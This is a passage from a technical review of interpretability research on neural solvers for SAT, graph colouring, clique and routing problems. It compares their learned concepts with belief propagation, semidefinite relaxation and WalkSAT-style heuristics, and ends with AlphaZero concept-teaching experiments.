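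In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores dropped to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word appeared.

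Autoencoders may score well on random networks because text already has a structure that even random layers preserve. Features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores are not evidence that autoencoders have found something the network learned, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

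Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. On Gemma 2 2B, autoencoders whose dictionaries had to stay close to their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 for editing specific facts in the model's output, and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. A feature can therefore have a convincing name even when its dictionary has learned very little.

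These results may not carry over to route planning. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A TSP encoder receives each city's position directly, and its layers add to that information instead of replacing it, so even an untrained encoder could produce features that look like boundaries and separators. Cluster features would be less likely to appear without training. Narad and colleagues could test this by fitting the same autoencoder to a copy of their solver with random weights, then naming the features from both networks without knowing which network each came from.

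## Theory: which algorithms message-passing solvers can resemble

A label such as "support" describes what an embedding represents at one moment. Some researchers describe the whole run by comparing a solver's rounds with the steps of a known algorithm, usually belief propagation or semidefinite relaxation. Support arises in both as a by-product, so finding it in a network's embeddings does not show which algorithm the network resembles, or that "support" is the only good description of what it computes.

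### Belief propagation

Belief propagation estimates each variable's marginal, which is the share of satisfying assignments in which the variable is true. It works in rounds on the graph of variables and clauses:

1. Each variable sends each of its clauses a probability of being true, computed from the messages of its other clauses.
2. Each clause sends each of its variables a weight for "true" and a weight for "false". The value that makes the clause true gets weight 1. The other value gets the probability that at least one of the clause's other literals is true.
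3. Each variable multiplies its weights for "true" and its weights for "false", then rescales the two products to add up to 1.

In the formula (x or y) and (not-y or z), z appears only in the second clause, so without that clause it is true with probability 1/2. The second clause therefore gives y weight 1/2 for true and 1 for false, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The first clause then gives x weight 1 for true and 1/3 for false, so x is true with probability 3/4. This is correct, because the formula has four satisfying assignments and x is true in three of them.

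The estimates are exact when the graph has no loops. Most formulas have loops, and near the satisfiability threshold, variables that are far apart in the graph become correlated, which makes the estimates unreliable. Survey propagation works better in this case because it allows a third value, "undecided". To get a solution from either method, a program uses a procedure called decimation, in which it fixes the variables with the most extreme estimates, simplifies the formula and runs the method again.

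When the estimates are all close to 0 or 1 and the likely values satisfy the formula, a clause gives a variable's opposite value a weight near zero only if the clause's other literals are all false, so the number of such weights is the variable's support. Each one moves the estimate closer to 0 or 1, so confidence grows with support.

### Semidefinite relaxation

Semidefinite relaxation is easiest to see in the Max-Cut problem, which is to split a graph's vertices into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between them. If each vertex has the value 1 or −1 for its side, an edge contributes ½(1 − xᵢxⱼ), which is 1 when its ends differ and 0 when they match. The relaxation replaces each value with a vector of length 1 and each product with a dot product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A simple way to improve the vectors is to repeat the step

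vᵢ ← normalise(vᵢ − η Σ vⱼ), summed over the neighbours j of i

Each vertex's vector moves away from its neighbours' vectors by an amount that depends on η and is then rescaled to length 1. The update uses only the vertex's neighbours, so this is message passing. At the end, a random plane through the origin divides the vectors into two groups, a step known as rounding.

In a triangle, for example, any split of the vertices cuts at most two of the three edges. The relaxation's best vectors point 120° apart, which gives each edge 3/4 and a total of 2.25, more than any split can reach. A random plane separates each pair of vectors with probability 2/3, so rounding cuts two edges on average. Goemans and Williamson proved in 1995 that, for every graph, rounding gives on average at least 87.8% of the best cut.

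For SAT, let u be the extra vector that stands for "true". The clause (x or not-y) gets the value

¼(1 + u·vₓ) + ¼(1 − u·v_y) + ¼(1 + vₓ·v_y)

If every vector equals u or −u, this expression is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. Clauses with more literals need more complicated expressions.

### The triangle as an ideal colouring

For 3-colouring, the relaxation requires neighbouring vertices to have vectors 120° apart. If the graph has a legal colouring, one ideal solution uses the three vectors that run from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, one for each colour. Shoham and colleagues compare this with the triangle in GNN-GCP's successful runs. (The appendix that sets out the relaxation has its scaling factor upside down, and it requires the angle for every pair of vertices instead of only for neighbours.)

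Some ideal solutions do not form a triangle. A vertex's neighbours must point 120° away from it, but in three dimensions those directions form a circle, so the neighbours need not fall into two colour groups. Shoham and colleagues liken GNN-GCP's failed runs to such solutions. They cite a 2007 proof by Coja-Oghlan, Krivelevich and Vilenchik that the triangle is the only solution for some kinds of random graph.

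All of this is analogy, because GNN-GCP was not trained on the relaxation's objective and the study does not measure that objective on the embeddings. The geometry does allow a more precise comparison. If the red and green vertices are exactly at their corners, a blue vertex with at least one red and one green neighbour must be at the blue corner, whether its support is 1 or 4, because no other direction is 120° from both red and green. A blue vertex with only red neighbours has more freedom and would appear somewhere on the side of the triangle between blue and green.

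In the plot from Shoham and colleagues, the vertex with support 4 was near a corner, while the vertices with support 1 and 0 were close together near the middle. This fits a graded notion of support better than a finished relaxation. However, an unfinished relaxation might look similar, since more neighbours push a vertex harder, and three vertices are too few to tell which explanation is right.

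### NeuroSAT compared with both algorithms

In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) tested the comparison on a smaller NeuroSAT. Its embeddings had 16 numbers instead of 128, it sent them directly as messages, and its vote was linear. By training on small formulas first and gradually adding larger ones, they matched the original design's 85% accuracy in 34 minutes instead of over five hours.

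The linear vote makes this network's answer depend only on the average literal embedding. A direction on which x and not-x have opposite values cancels out in that average, so the answer can't come from the direction that separates true from false. The separation is still informative, since accuracy was again 85% when the researchers removed the vote and classified formulas by how cleanly the embeddings formed two clusters.

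To test the link with semidefinite relaxation, they ran the network on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. After each round, they computed the relaxation's objective from the embeddings, using the average embedding of true literals as u. The objective rose over the rounds but usually stayed below the value a semidefinite solver reached. Further optimisation from the network's final embeddings closed most of the gaps.

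The rise is weak evidence for the relaxation in particular, because once the embeddings form two opposite clusters, the objective equals the number of true clauses, which WalkSAT also tends to increase. Closing the gaps is not very informative either, because the relaxation is convex and a good solver should reach the optimum from almost any start.

The comparison with belief propagation gave a clearer result. The researchers ran both methods once on satisfiable formulas, without decimation, and counted a formula as solved if the method found a satisfying assignment.

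| Formulas | Network, solved | Belief propagation, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40 variables | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| Latin squares, 9 × 9 | 47.5% | 15.0% |
| Logical circuits | 85.2% | 0.5% |
| Sudoku | 17.5% | 6.0% |

The network did not learn plain belief propagation. Adding decimation, with 16 random starting embeddings per formula, raised its result on the random formulas to 94%. This does not show that the network works like belief propagation, because any solver that gives a confidence for each variable could use decimation.

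Different random starts also led the network to different solutions. Exact marginals depend only on the formula, so a network that computed them would give the same values every time. Settling on one of several solutions is more like optimisation. Hůla and colleagues say they have no precise theoretical model of how the network updates its embeddings.

### The MaxSAT description and larger formulas

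Mojžíšek and colleagues use their account of these networks as MaxSAT optimisers, described earlier, to explain why a network can solve formulas larger than those it trained on. If each round improves the current assignment a little, a larger formula needs more rounds.

Networks trained only to classify formulas look for good assignments even when no perfect one exists. In NeuroSAT-style datasets, the last clause alone makes a formula unsatisfiable, so the best assignment leaves exactly one clause false. A random assignment to 40 variables leaves about 21 false. When assignments were read from the networks' clusters, they left just 2.6 clauses false on average in the best case. Another network, trained on assignments, reached the optimum on 95.6% of such formulas, but this is weaker evidence because its training targets came from a MaxSAT program.

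More rounds help only up to a point. That network was trained on formulas with up to 40 variables and solved 79% of the satisfiable formulas at that size. Within 100 rounds, it solved 17% of those with 200 variables and 3% of those with 400. A network trained on formulas with up to 100 variables solved 36.5% of those with 400. A general-purpose optimiser would depend less on the sizes it was trained on.

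Mojžíšek and colleagues interpret the update equations as gradient descent on a sphere, but they leave deriving an objective from a trained network to future work. They also note that the implicit objective, unlike the one in semidefinite relaxation, can't be convex, because runs sometimes get stuck in poor solutions. On some formulas, the number of false clauses increases between rounds.

### Networks designed to match semidefinite programs

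*Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (Yau, Karalias and colleagues, 2023) starts from an algorithm. It proves that gradient descent on a general semidefinite relaxation is a form of message passing, and that it comes within any chosen error ε of the relaxation's optimum. The relaxation covers every problem that asks for as many satisfied constraints as possible, including Max-Cut and MaxSAT with a fixed clause length. If the Unique Games Conjecture (Khot, 2002) is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better approximation ratio for these problems.

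The network OptGNN adds trainable matrices to these steps, so some setting of its weights solves the relaxation. The proof does not show that training finds such a setting. Its bound on the number of layers grows as Φ⁴/ε⁴, where Φ is the size of the problem, about 3,200 for a 3-SAT formula with 400 clauses. With ε = 0.1 and constants ignored, that is about 10¹⁸ layers. The theorem also uses a graph with extra nodes for groups of variables that share a clause, so it does not apply to NeuroSAT's graph.

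The trained networks were small enough to run in about a hundredth of a second per formula. The table gives the average number of false clauses on random 3-SAT formulas with 100 variables and 400 clauses.

| Method | False clauses |
|---|---|
| WalkSAT, 100 restarts | 0.14 |
| WalkSAT, 1 restart | 0.94 |
| Survey propagation | 3.32 |
| OptGNN | 4.46 |
| Gradient descent on the relaxation | 6.85 |
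| Low-rank semidefinite solver | 12.38 |

OptGNN outperformed two direct methods for solving the relaxation that inspired it. Yau and colleagues attribute such gains to weights that adapt to the training data. So even though the network was built to imitate a semidefinite program, saying that it solves the relaxation doesn't fully describe what it does after training.

### Where the descriptions differ

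An algorithm describes how embeddings change, and a concept describes what they hold at a given moment, so both descriptions can be true of the same network. For example, the concept of support appears in belief propagation as confidence, and in a continuous relaxation as the slope calculated earlier.

The descriptions make different predictions about which variables should look alike. The table uses the worked formula with all four variables true. Its last column shows where each variable's vector can lie if the other three vectors equal u. That column assumes a relaxation that multiplies one factor per literal, (1 − v·u)/2 for an unnegated variable and (1 + v·u)/2 for a negated one, as in a loss function that Hůla and colleagues tried.

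| Variable | Support | Marginal | Position in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 5/8 | must equal u |
| y | 1 | 4/8 | must equal u |
| z | 0 | 4/8 | free |
| w | 0 | 5/8 | free |

The embedding of x would resemble that of w if embeddings followed marginals, and that of y if they followed support. The relaxation groups the variables as support does here, but it does not distinguish support 1 from support 3, because a single supported clause is enough to fix the vector.

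NeuroSAT's PC1 values fall between these predictions. They separate support 0 from the rest, as the relaxation predicts, but they also move outwards as support grows from 1 to 3, which belief propagation predicts and the relaxation, at its optimum, does not. Computing exact marginals for small formulas would help to distinguish the accounts. This would take little compute, since the formulas with 3 to 40 variables that Mojžíšek and colleagues used had a median of only seven solutions.

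Another experiment by Mojžíšek and colleagues suggests that the embeddings hold more than an assignment and its support. They trained a version of the network that periodically rounds its embeddings to true or false and starts again from the result. With about 300 message-passing steps in total, accuracy on formulas with 100 variables was 68.7% when the network rounded every 20 steps and 76.7% when it rounded every 42. Rebuilding support from an assignment takes only about one step, so frequent rounding probably destroys something that takes longer to build. The procedure also changes some values at random each time, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

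### Limits of message passing on hard formulas

PC1 values matched support less well in failed NeuroSAT runs, and Shoham and colleagues took this as a sign that the network relies on support. Another possible explanation is that message passing cannot handle some formulas, which causes both the failure and the weaker match.

Chen and Yang (2019) argue in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* that networks like NeuroSAT cannot imitate the conventional programs that prove a formula unsatisfiable. Those programs simplify the formula or add new clauses as they search, whereas the network's graph stays fixed. The argument is stronger for added clauses, which have no node to hold them, than for deleted ones, which a network could mark as deleted in their embeddings. Chen and Yang do not claim to prove that such networks can never certify unsatisfiability.

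Another construction uses message-passing functions to imitate WalkSAT. False clauses get an embedding of zero, literals in those clauses receive random vectors, and the literal with the longest vector flips. Choosing the longest vector requires a comparison across the whole formula, which one round of local messages cannot make. The construction also flips one variable at a time, while NeuroSAT flips tens per round early on. It shows at most that a network could resemble local search, and NeuroSAT's behaviour does not match it closely.

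If these networks only search for solutions, they have no separate way to recognise that a formula has none. A failed run on a satisfiable formula then ends much like a run on an unsatisfiable one, with an assignment that leaves a few clauses false. Support is then calculated from an unfinished search, so there is less reason to expect it to show a clean pattern.

Skenderi (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Difficulties of Learning GNN-based SAT Solvers*, gives a reason why the search itself might fail. A network has to compress information from a fast-growing number of distant nodes into embeddings of fixed size, a problem called oversquashing. It is worst at bottlenecks in the graph, which show up as edges with negative curvature. For an edge between a literal in d clauses and a clause with k literals, the curvature is at least

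2/d + 2/k − 2

when d and k are both greater than 1, and close to this value in large random formulas. As density rises, d grows and the curvature approaches 2/k − 2, which is −4/3 for 3-SAT and −3/2 for 4-SAT. Skenderi proved this limit. The step from curvature to failure relies on an earlier theorem by Topping and colleagues about edges whose curvature is close to −2, and typical edges in 3-SAT never get that close.

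The measurements do not isolate curvature either. Skenderi rewired the test graphs to make them less curved, and NeuroSAT's success rate rose from 69% to 82% on 3-SAT and from 44% to 69% on 4-SAT. But rewiring also changes the problem, as Skenderi acknowledges. A new edge between a literal and a clause adds that literal to the clause, which makes the clause easier to satisfy, so any solver might have improved. Running WalkSAT on both versions would show by how much. A measure that combined curvature and density had a correlation of 0.98 with NeuroSAT's error rate, compared with 0.32 for density alone, but this comparison uses only four datasets.

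The results of Shoham and colleagues also count against curvature as the main cause. By the formula above, average curvature in random 3-SAT goes from about −0.98 at density 3.75 to −1.02 at density 4.25, while NeuroSAT's success rate fell from 100% to 43%. Yet NeuroSAT solved all the planted instances with density 15, which have an average curvature of about −1.24. These instances contain strong local clues to their solution, so a bottleneck may do little harm. Near the threshold, correlations between distant variables matter more, and these correlations also make belief propagation fail.

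Comparing runs on the same formula would separate the explanations. The graph is identical in every run, so neither curvature nor density can explain why support is clearer in some runs than in others. Hůla and colleagues have already shown that the same formula can be solved in one run and not in another. On random formulas with 40 variables, using 32 random starts instead of one raised the share solved from 80% to 89%, so nearly half of the failures depended on the starting embeddings.

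A network whose embeddings show a clearer pattern may not solve more problems. Skenderi also trained a version of NeuroSAT that adjusts each message according to the curvature of its edge. On 4-SAT, it solved 43.6% of the problems, the same as the ordinary version. But in a plot of the literal embeddings, a straight line could separate true literals from false ones only for the adjusted version.

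## Usefulness: does the concept help solve the problem?

The definition that Shoham and colleagues adopted requires a concept to be useful. A concept could meet this requirement by improving a different algorithm, such as WalkSAT, or because the studied network depends on it. Most of the evidence is of the first kind, but a concept can improve another algorithm even if the network doesn't use it.

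Support can improve WalkSAT even when there is no neural network to explain. *Learning Interpretable Heuristics for WalkSAT* (Interian and Bernardini, 2023) scores each variable in a false clause with a weighted sum of five quantities, using weights set by reinforcement learning. One quantity is based on support, which the paper calls the "break value", and the other four describe how recently the variable flipped. On random formulas with 50 variables near the threshold, support got a weight of −21.1, so variables with high support rarely flipped. The other four weights were between −0.9 and −2.9. The rule needed a median of 119 flips per formula, compared with 356 for WalkSAT. The gain would have been the same if the idea of using support had come from NeuroSAT's embeddings, so such a gain is not evidence about what happens inside NeuroSAT.

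A network can also depend on something that helps no other algorithm. Zhang and colleagues found that setting dimensions 31 and 97 of LEHD's final embeddings to zero ruined its tours, but those two numbers would not help any other solver.

### NeuroSAT as a textbook algorithm

Shoham and colleagues used their five labels to rewrite NeuroSAT as a short algorithm:

1. Set every variable by majority vote (round 1).
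2. Compute the support of every variable (rounds 1 to 30).
3. In each of rounds 31 to 500, pick one variable at random, with a probability that depends on its support, and flip it.
4. Return the assignment after round 500.

The probabilities in step 3 come from the flips in 100 runs of NeuroSAT on formulas with 1,500 variables and density 4.1. Variables with support 0 flipped most often, followed by those with support 1 and then support 2. The order was the same at the other densities in the dense set. Shoham and colleagues describe the result as pseudocode that captures NeuroSAT's guiding principles, not as an exact copy.

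Step 2 replaces the part of the run in which NeuroSAT makes most of its changes, a part the researchers cannot explain. By a rough calculation, this leaves much of the work undone. A formula with 1,500 variables and density 4.1 has 6,150 clauses, and the majority vote leaves about 350 of them false. The textbook version has 470 flips to repair them. The rule that Interian and Bernardini learned needed a median of about 4,000 flips on formulas with only 200 variables, although at the harder density of 4.26.

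Step 3 also leaves out which clauses are false, information that every version of WalkSAT uses. When ten false clauses remain, they contain at most 30 of the 1,500 variables, so an algorithm that picks variables by support alone would pick one of those variables about once in 50 flips. Its other flips would change nothing important or break true clauses.

The study gives no success rate for the textbook algorithm. It tests a modified version of WalkSAT instead, so there is no direct evidence that the rewritten algorithm can solve the formulas NeuroSAT solves.

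### SupportSAT-01

Like WalkSAT, the modified algorithm, SupportSAT-01, picks variables from false clauses. It flips a random variable with support 0 with probability 2/3, and one with support 1 with probability 1/3. The description does not specify what happens when no variable in a false clause has support 0 or 1.

Shoham and colleagues compared SupportSAT-01 with WalkSAT, a variant called WalkSAT++, and NeuroSAT on 40 random formulas with 1,500 variables and density 4.1. All four started from the majority vote. NeuroSAT converged fastest, followed by SupportSAT-01, WalkSAT++ and WalkSAT. SupportSAT-01 converged about 1.5 times faster than WalkSAT. NeuroSAT's lead is hard to interpret if the comparison counts steps, because one round of NeuroSAT updates every embedding and can flip tens of variables, while one step of WalkSAT flips a single variable.

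WalkSAT++ already used support, since it flips a variable with support 0 whenever it can and otherwise makes an ordinary WalkSAT move. Shoham and colleagues take it from a 2005 paper by Seitz, Alava and Orponen, *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, which presents this rule as WalkSAT itself. Schwardt and Budich (2026), in *Targeting Clause Type Distributions*, also describe standard WalkSAT as always preferring "free" moves, meaning flips of variables with support 0. The usual version of plain WalkSAT uses support too. Except when it makes a random move, it flips the variable with the least support in the chosen clause. The experiment therefore compares different ways of using support and has no competitor that ignores it.

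The speed-up may instead come from SupportSAT-01's wider choice of variables to flip. WalkSAT picks one false clause and chooses among its three variables, while SupportSAT-01 chooses among the variables of all the false clauses. According to Schwardt and Budich, about 46% of the clauses have exactly one true literal in a typical solution of a random formula, which gives an average support of about 1.9 at density 4.1. If support follows a Poisson distribution, about 15% of the variables have none, and a clause with three random variables contains such a variable only 39% of the time. SupportSAT-01 can almost always find one as long as many clauses are false. Testing a version of WalkSAT++ that also searched all the false clauses would show how much of the speed-up comes from the wider choice and how much from the flip rates inspired by NeuroSAT.

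The baseline's settings also matter. Shoham and colleagues tried values of the random-move probability *p* in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.1. Seitz and colleagues found that the best value near the threshold was about 0.57. With that value, WalkSAT solved formulas with 100,000 variables at densities slightly above 4.2, and the number of flips grew linearly with the number of variables. With *p* at 0.45, the linear growth held only up to a density of about 4.1. A low *p* may look best in a short test because it quickly reduces the number of false clauses, but it can leave the search stuck later. The two studies may also apply *p* at different points in the algorithm, which would make the values hard to compare.

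A more natural competitor is probSAT, which Balint and Schöning published in 2012, six years before NeuroSAT. It picks a false clause at random and then chooses one of its variables with a probability that depends only on support. For 3-SAT, *Improving probability selecting based weights for Satisfiability Problem* (2020) gives each variable the weight

(0.9 + support)^(−cb)

where cb is a constant. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) uses 2.3, the value that Balint and Schöning suggested for random 3-SAT. If the three variables in a false clause have support 0, 1 and 2, their weights are about 1.27, 0.23 and 0.09, so probSAT flips them with probabilities of 80%, 14% and 5%. This is the same kind of rule that Shoham and colleagues derived from NeuroSAT's flips, with a specified formula and a focus on false clauses. ProbSAT does very well on random formulas near the threshold, and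 a parallel version won the parallel track of the 2014 SAT Competition. The NeuroSAT study does not compare SupportSAT-01 with it.

Quantities other than support can also help. Schwardt and Budich built a local search called TSAT, which also tracks how a flip would change the number of clauses with one, two and three true literals, and steers these numbers towards a target. They tested it on formulas with 1,000 variables, density 5 and a hidden solution with chosen proportions of each clause type. For many of these proportions, WalkSAT solved none of 100 formulas in 100 attempts each. TSAT's average success rate was at least 0.6% per attempt for all the proportions tested, which is enough to solve most formulas with repeated attempts. NeuroSAT's clause embeddings also seem to separate clauses by their number of true literals, so the network may have access to more than support. It would be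 worth comparing its first 30 rounds with a rule based on all the clause types.

### Two read-out rules for cliques

The finding that clique networks rank vertices by degree led to a change in how their scores are turned into a solution. Shoham and colleagues compared two rules for doing this. The top-k rule sorts the vertices by score, then goes down the list, adding each vertex that has an edge to all those already chosen. It stops when it has *k* vertices or reaches the end. Least-probable removal (LPR) starts with the whole graph, removes the vertex with the lowest score, recomputes the scores on the remaining graph, and repeats until the remaining vertices form a clique.

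A small example, with degree as the score, shows why removal can do better. Suppose a, b, c and d form a clique, and another vertex h has edges to a and to five outer vertices that have no other neighbours. The degrees are 6 for h, 4 for a, 3 for b, c and d, and 1 for the outer vertices. The top-k rule takes h and then a, and stops with a clique of two because no other vertex has edges to both. LPR first removes the five outer vertices, which lowers the degree of h to 1. It then removes h and finds the clique of four.

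LPR takes longer because it recomputes the scores up to *n* times. It took 25 seconds on average and 90 seconds on the largest graph, which had 47,000 vertices. The table gives the size of the clique found as a share of the true maximum, or of the planted clique on synthetic graphs.

| Graphs | Top-k | LPR |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic, medium | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic, hard | 0.55 | 0.55 |
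| YouTube | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| IMDB | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Orkut | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| COLLAB | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Twitter | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Facebook | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Average of the six real collections | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The jump from 0.55 to 0.99 on medium graphs is largely due to how Shoham and colleagues defined "medium". Their medium graphs have clique sizes at which, without a network, removing vertices by degree is reliable and picking them by degree is not. The network's scores rank the vertices of these graphs almost exactly by degree, so both rules should give about the same results with the network as without it. The same reasoning applies to the easy graphs, where both rules work, and the hard ones, where neither is reliable. These results are further evidence that the network ranks vertices by degree, but they do not show that it improves on using degree alone.

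Nobody sorted the real graphs by which rule worked, so the gain on them does not follow from a definition. On the Facebook graphs, about a quarter of the clique's vertices started in the lowest quarter of PC1 values, yet LPR raised the score from 0.71 to 0.99. Shoham and colleagues explain that clique vertices tend to rise in the ranking as removal proceeds, while other vertices fall, as h did in the example. The average gives the ten Facebook graphs the same weight as the 16,386 YouTube graphs, which have about eight vertices on average and left almost no room for improvement.

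Removing vertices by degree is an established heuristic, which Feige and Ron analysed in 2010. For the real graphs, the main paper gives only the network's results and refers readers to a supplement for the comparison with classical algorithms. If removing vertices by degree alone also averaged 0.96 on these graphs, the concept would be useful and the network unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, the network would have to be using information beyond degree, and "degree ranking" would be an incomplete label.

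### A code change suggested by probing

In the routing study, Zhang and colleagues got an idea for improving LEHD from where the probes found information. LEHD concentrates its strong values in a few dimensions, and they guessed that encouraging this would help it further on larger maps. With a few lines of code, they added a term to the training loss that rewards sparse embeddings in the last layer. They trained LEHD on 100-city maps with four strengths of the penalty, then tested it on larger maps and on TSPLIB, a standard collection of problems whose cities are not spread evenly. The table shows the optimality gap (lower is better).

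| Test | No penalty | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cities | 0.57% | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 200 cities | 0.86% | 0.88% | 0.86% | 0.73% | 0.82% |
| 1,000 cities | 3.17% | 2.87% | 2.93% | 2.97% | 3.05% |
| TSPLIB | 5.26% | 4.94% | 4.99% | 5.05% | 8.61% |

Every penalty strength reduced the gap on 1,000 cities, by at most 0.30 percentage points. The best strength for 200 cities was different, and the strongest penalty made results on TSPLIB much worse. Zhang and colleagues call this preliminary evidence and do not recommend the penalty for all models.

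If sparsity caused the improvement, it is a little odd that the weakest penalty helped most on 1,000 cities and TSPLIB. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute values in an embedding, a sum of a few hundred multiplied by 0.000001 adds only a few ten-thousandths to the loss. Retraining a network from a different random start can also change its results on larger maps, and the table gives only one figure for each setting. Several training runs without the penalty would show whether a change of 0.30 points is unusual.

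Even a reliable gain from the penalty would not support the labels "distance" and "avoiding short-sighted choices", because the penalty relies only on the observation that a few embedding dimensions hold large values. That pattern is visible in a plot of the embeddings, without any probe.

### Baselines and agreement on single problems

A convincing test of usefulness needs a baseline that applies the same human heuristic without the network. Omitting it is risky in this field because, as *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization* (2026) notes, neural methods may find worse solutions than very simple conventional ones while using far more computing power. *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics* (2026) uses comparison with a greedy rule as a diagnostic, since a network that consistently beats the rule must have learned some structure that the rule's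 local choices miss. If a concept is labeled "degree ranking", for example, a tie with that heuristic supports the label, while a clear win is evidence that the label is incomplete.

*Unsupervised Ordering for Maximum Clique* (2025) compares three orders in which an exact clique program, MaxCliqueDyn, can consider the vertices: one learned by a neural network, a random one, and one sorted by degree. On random graphs with 100 vertices, the learned order needed the fewest search steps at every edge probability except 0.1. It was fastest in seven of nine settings, and sorting by degree was fastest in the other two. The learned order therefore can't be just a ranking by degree. Producing it takes about a millisecond per graph, which matters when the search itself is short.

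The rewritten algorithm should match the network's choices on each problem as well as its average score, since two algorithms can solve the same share of problems in different ways. Wu and colleagues checked this for LTFT, the learned independent-set solver whose results were close to those of the greedy rule. On most random graphs with an average degree of at least 30, LTFT picked a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours, as the greedy rule does, in more than 85% of rounds. On graphs where it did so less often, it found smaller sets than the greedy rule, so its departures from the rule seem to have been mistakes.

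This is better evidence about LTFT's behaviour than a correlation between its embeddings and degree would be, because it concerns LTFT's actual choices. It still needs to be compared with chance, because even random choices would often agree with the rule near the end of a run, when few vertices remain and many of them tie for the fewest neighbours.

Wu and colleagues also split each solver's reconstructed sequence of choices into thirds. The strongest conventional solvers, and the learned solver LwD, often departed from the greedy rule in the first third and mostly followed it afterwards. A single agreement rate for the whole run would have hidden this change. It could also hide a change in NeuroSAT, where the textbook algorithm describes only the rounds after the 30th.

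A similar test for NeuroSAT would run it and a support-based rule on the same formulas, starting from the same majority-vote assignment. For each variable NeuroSAT flips, researchers would check how likely the rule was to choose that variable from those in false clauses. They would compare this likelihood with those for random choice and for a rule based on another quantity, such as the number of clauses a variable makes true.

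Researchers could also check whether NeuroSAT and the rule fail on the same formulas. At density 4.1, NeuroSAT solves 48% of formulas. An unrelated rule that also solved 48% would agree with it on about half of them by chance. Some formulas are harder for every method, so the agreement would have to exceed that between NeuroSAT and an unrelated solver. The dense planted instances would not help, because they usually have only one solution, so any two solvers that succeed must return the same assignment.

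## Teachability: passing a concept to another network or to people

The definition Shoham and colleagues adopted also requires a concept to be teachable, meaning that another network or a person can learn and use it. A fair test starts with a learner that lacks the concept, then compares lessons built around the concept with equally good lessons that aren't built around it.

The definition comes from a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues released the study as a preprint in 2023, titled *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The study includes the most careful teaching experiments in this literature.

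### Finding concept vectors in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any chess position, the network outputs a policy, which is a probability for each move, and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore lines of play and choose a move.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed in 2022 that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that human players did not have, so they could not start from a list of named concepts.

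They looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which means that the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with a worse line that it had also explored. If AlphaZero prefers a line because some concept is more present in it, there should be a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred line scores higher. They searched for it by solving

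minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t of the line

z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the numbers that one layer of the network computes for the positions at step t of the preferred and the worse line. The vector v represents the concept, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, and they added inequalities from worse lines that branch off later in the game.

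As written, the formula has a useless solution, the zero vector, which satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible norm. The computation must therefore exclude it somehow, for example by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two sides.

The study keeps concepts minimal by minimising the sum of a vector's absolute values, which favours vectors with few non-zero entries. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the preferred line's values exceeded the worse line's by (2, 0.5, 0) at one step and (1, 0, 0.5) at the next. With a required gap of 1, the solution is (1, 0, 0), which uses one number. Minimising the vector's ordinary length instead would give (0.8, 0, 0.4), which uses two.

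The problem is convex, so a standard program can reliably find the best vector. But layer 19, one of the two layers the researchers used, has 16,384 numbers per position, while a line a few dozen moves long gives only hundreds of inequalities. Some vector will therefore nearly always satisfy them, whatever AlphaZero's reason for its choice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position, so their claim to have found new concepts depends heavily on how they filtered the candidates.

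### Choosing examples and a student

To teach a concept, the researchers collected example positions, which they call prototypes. For a concept visible in a single position, the prototypes in the 2023 preprint are the 2.5% of positions with the highest concept score. The researchers used such concepts, with human labels, only to check their method. The concepts they went on to teach unfold over several moves. For these, a position is instead a prototype if the same vector v also satisfies the inequalities for the lines that the search explores from that position.

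The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. To find one that did not know the concept, the researchers measured how often the student's favourite move matched the teacher's on a set of test prototypes:

overlap = (number of positions where both prefer the same move) / (number of positions)

They chose the latest saved version with an overlap below 0.2, trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on one set of prototypes, and tested it on others.

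The student trains only on positions and the teacher's move probabilities, not on the concept vector, so the concept can reach it only through the choice of positions. The controls therefore used the same kind of training signal, but with positions chosen at random from AlphaZero's games.

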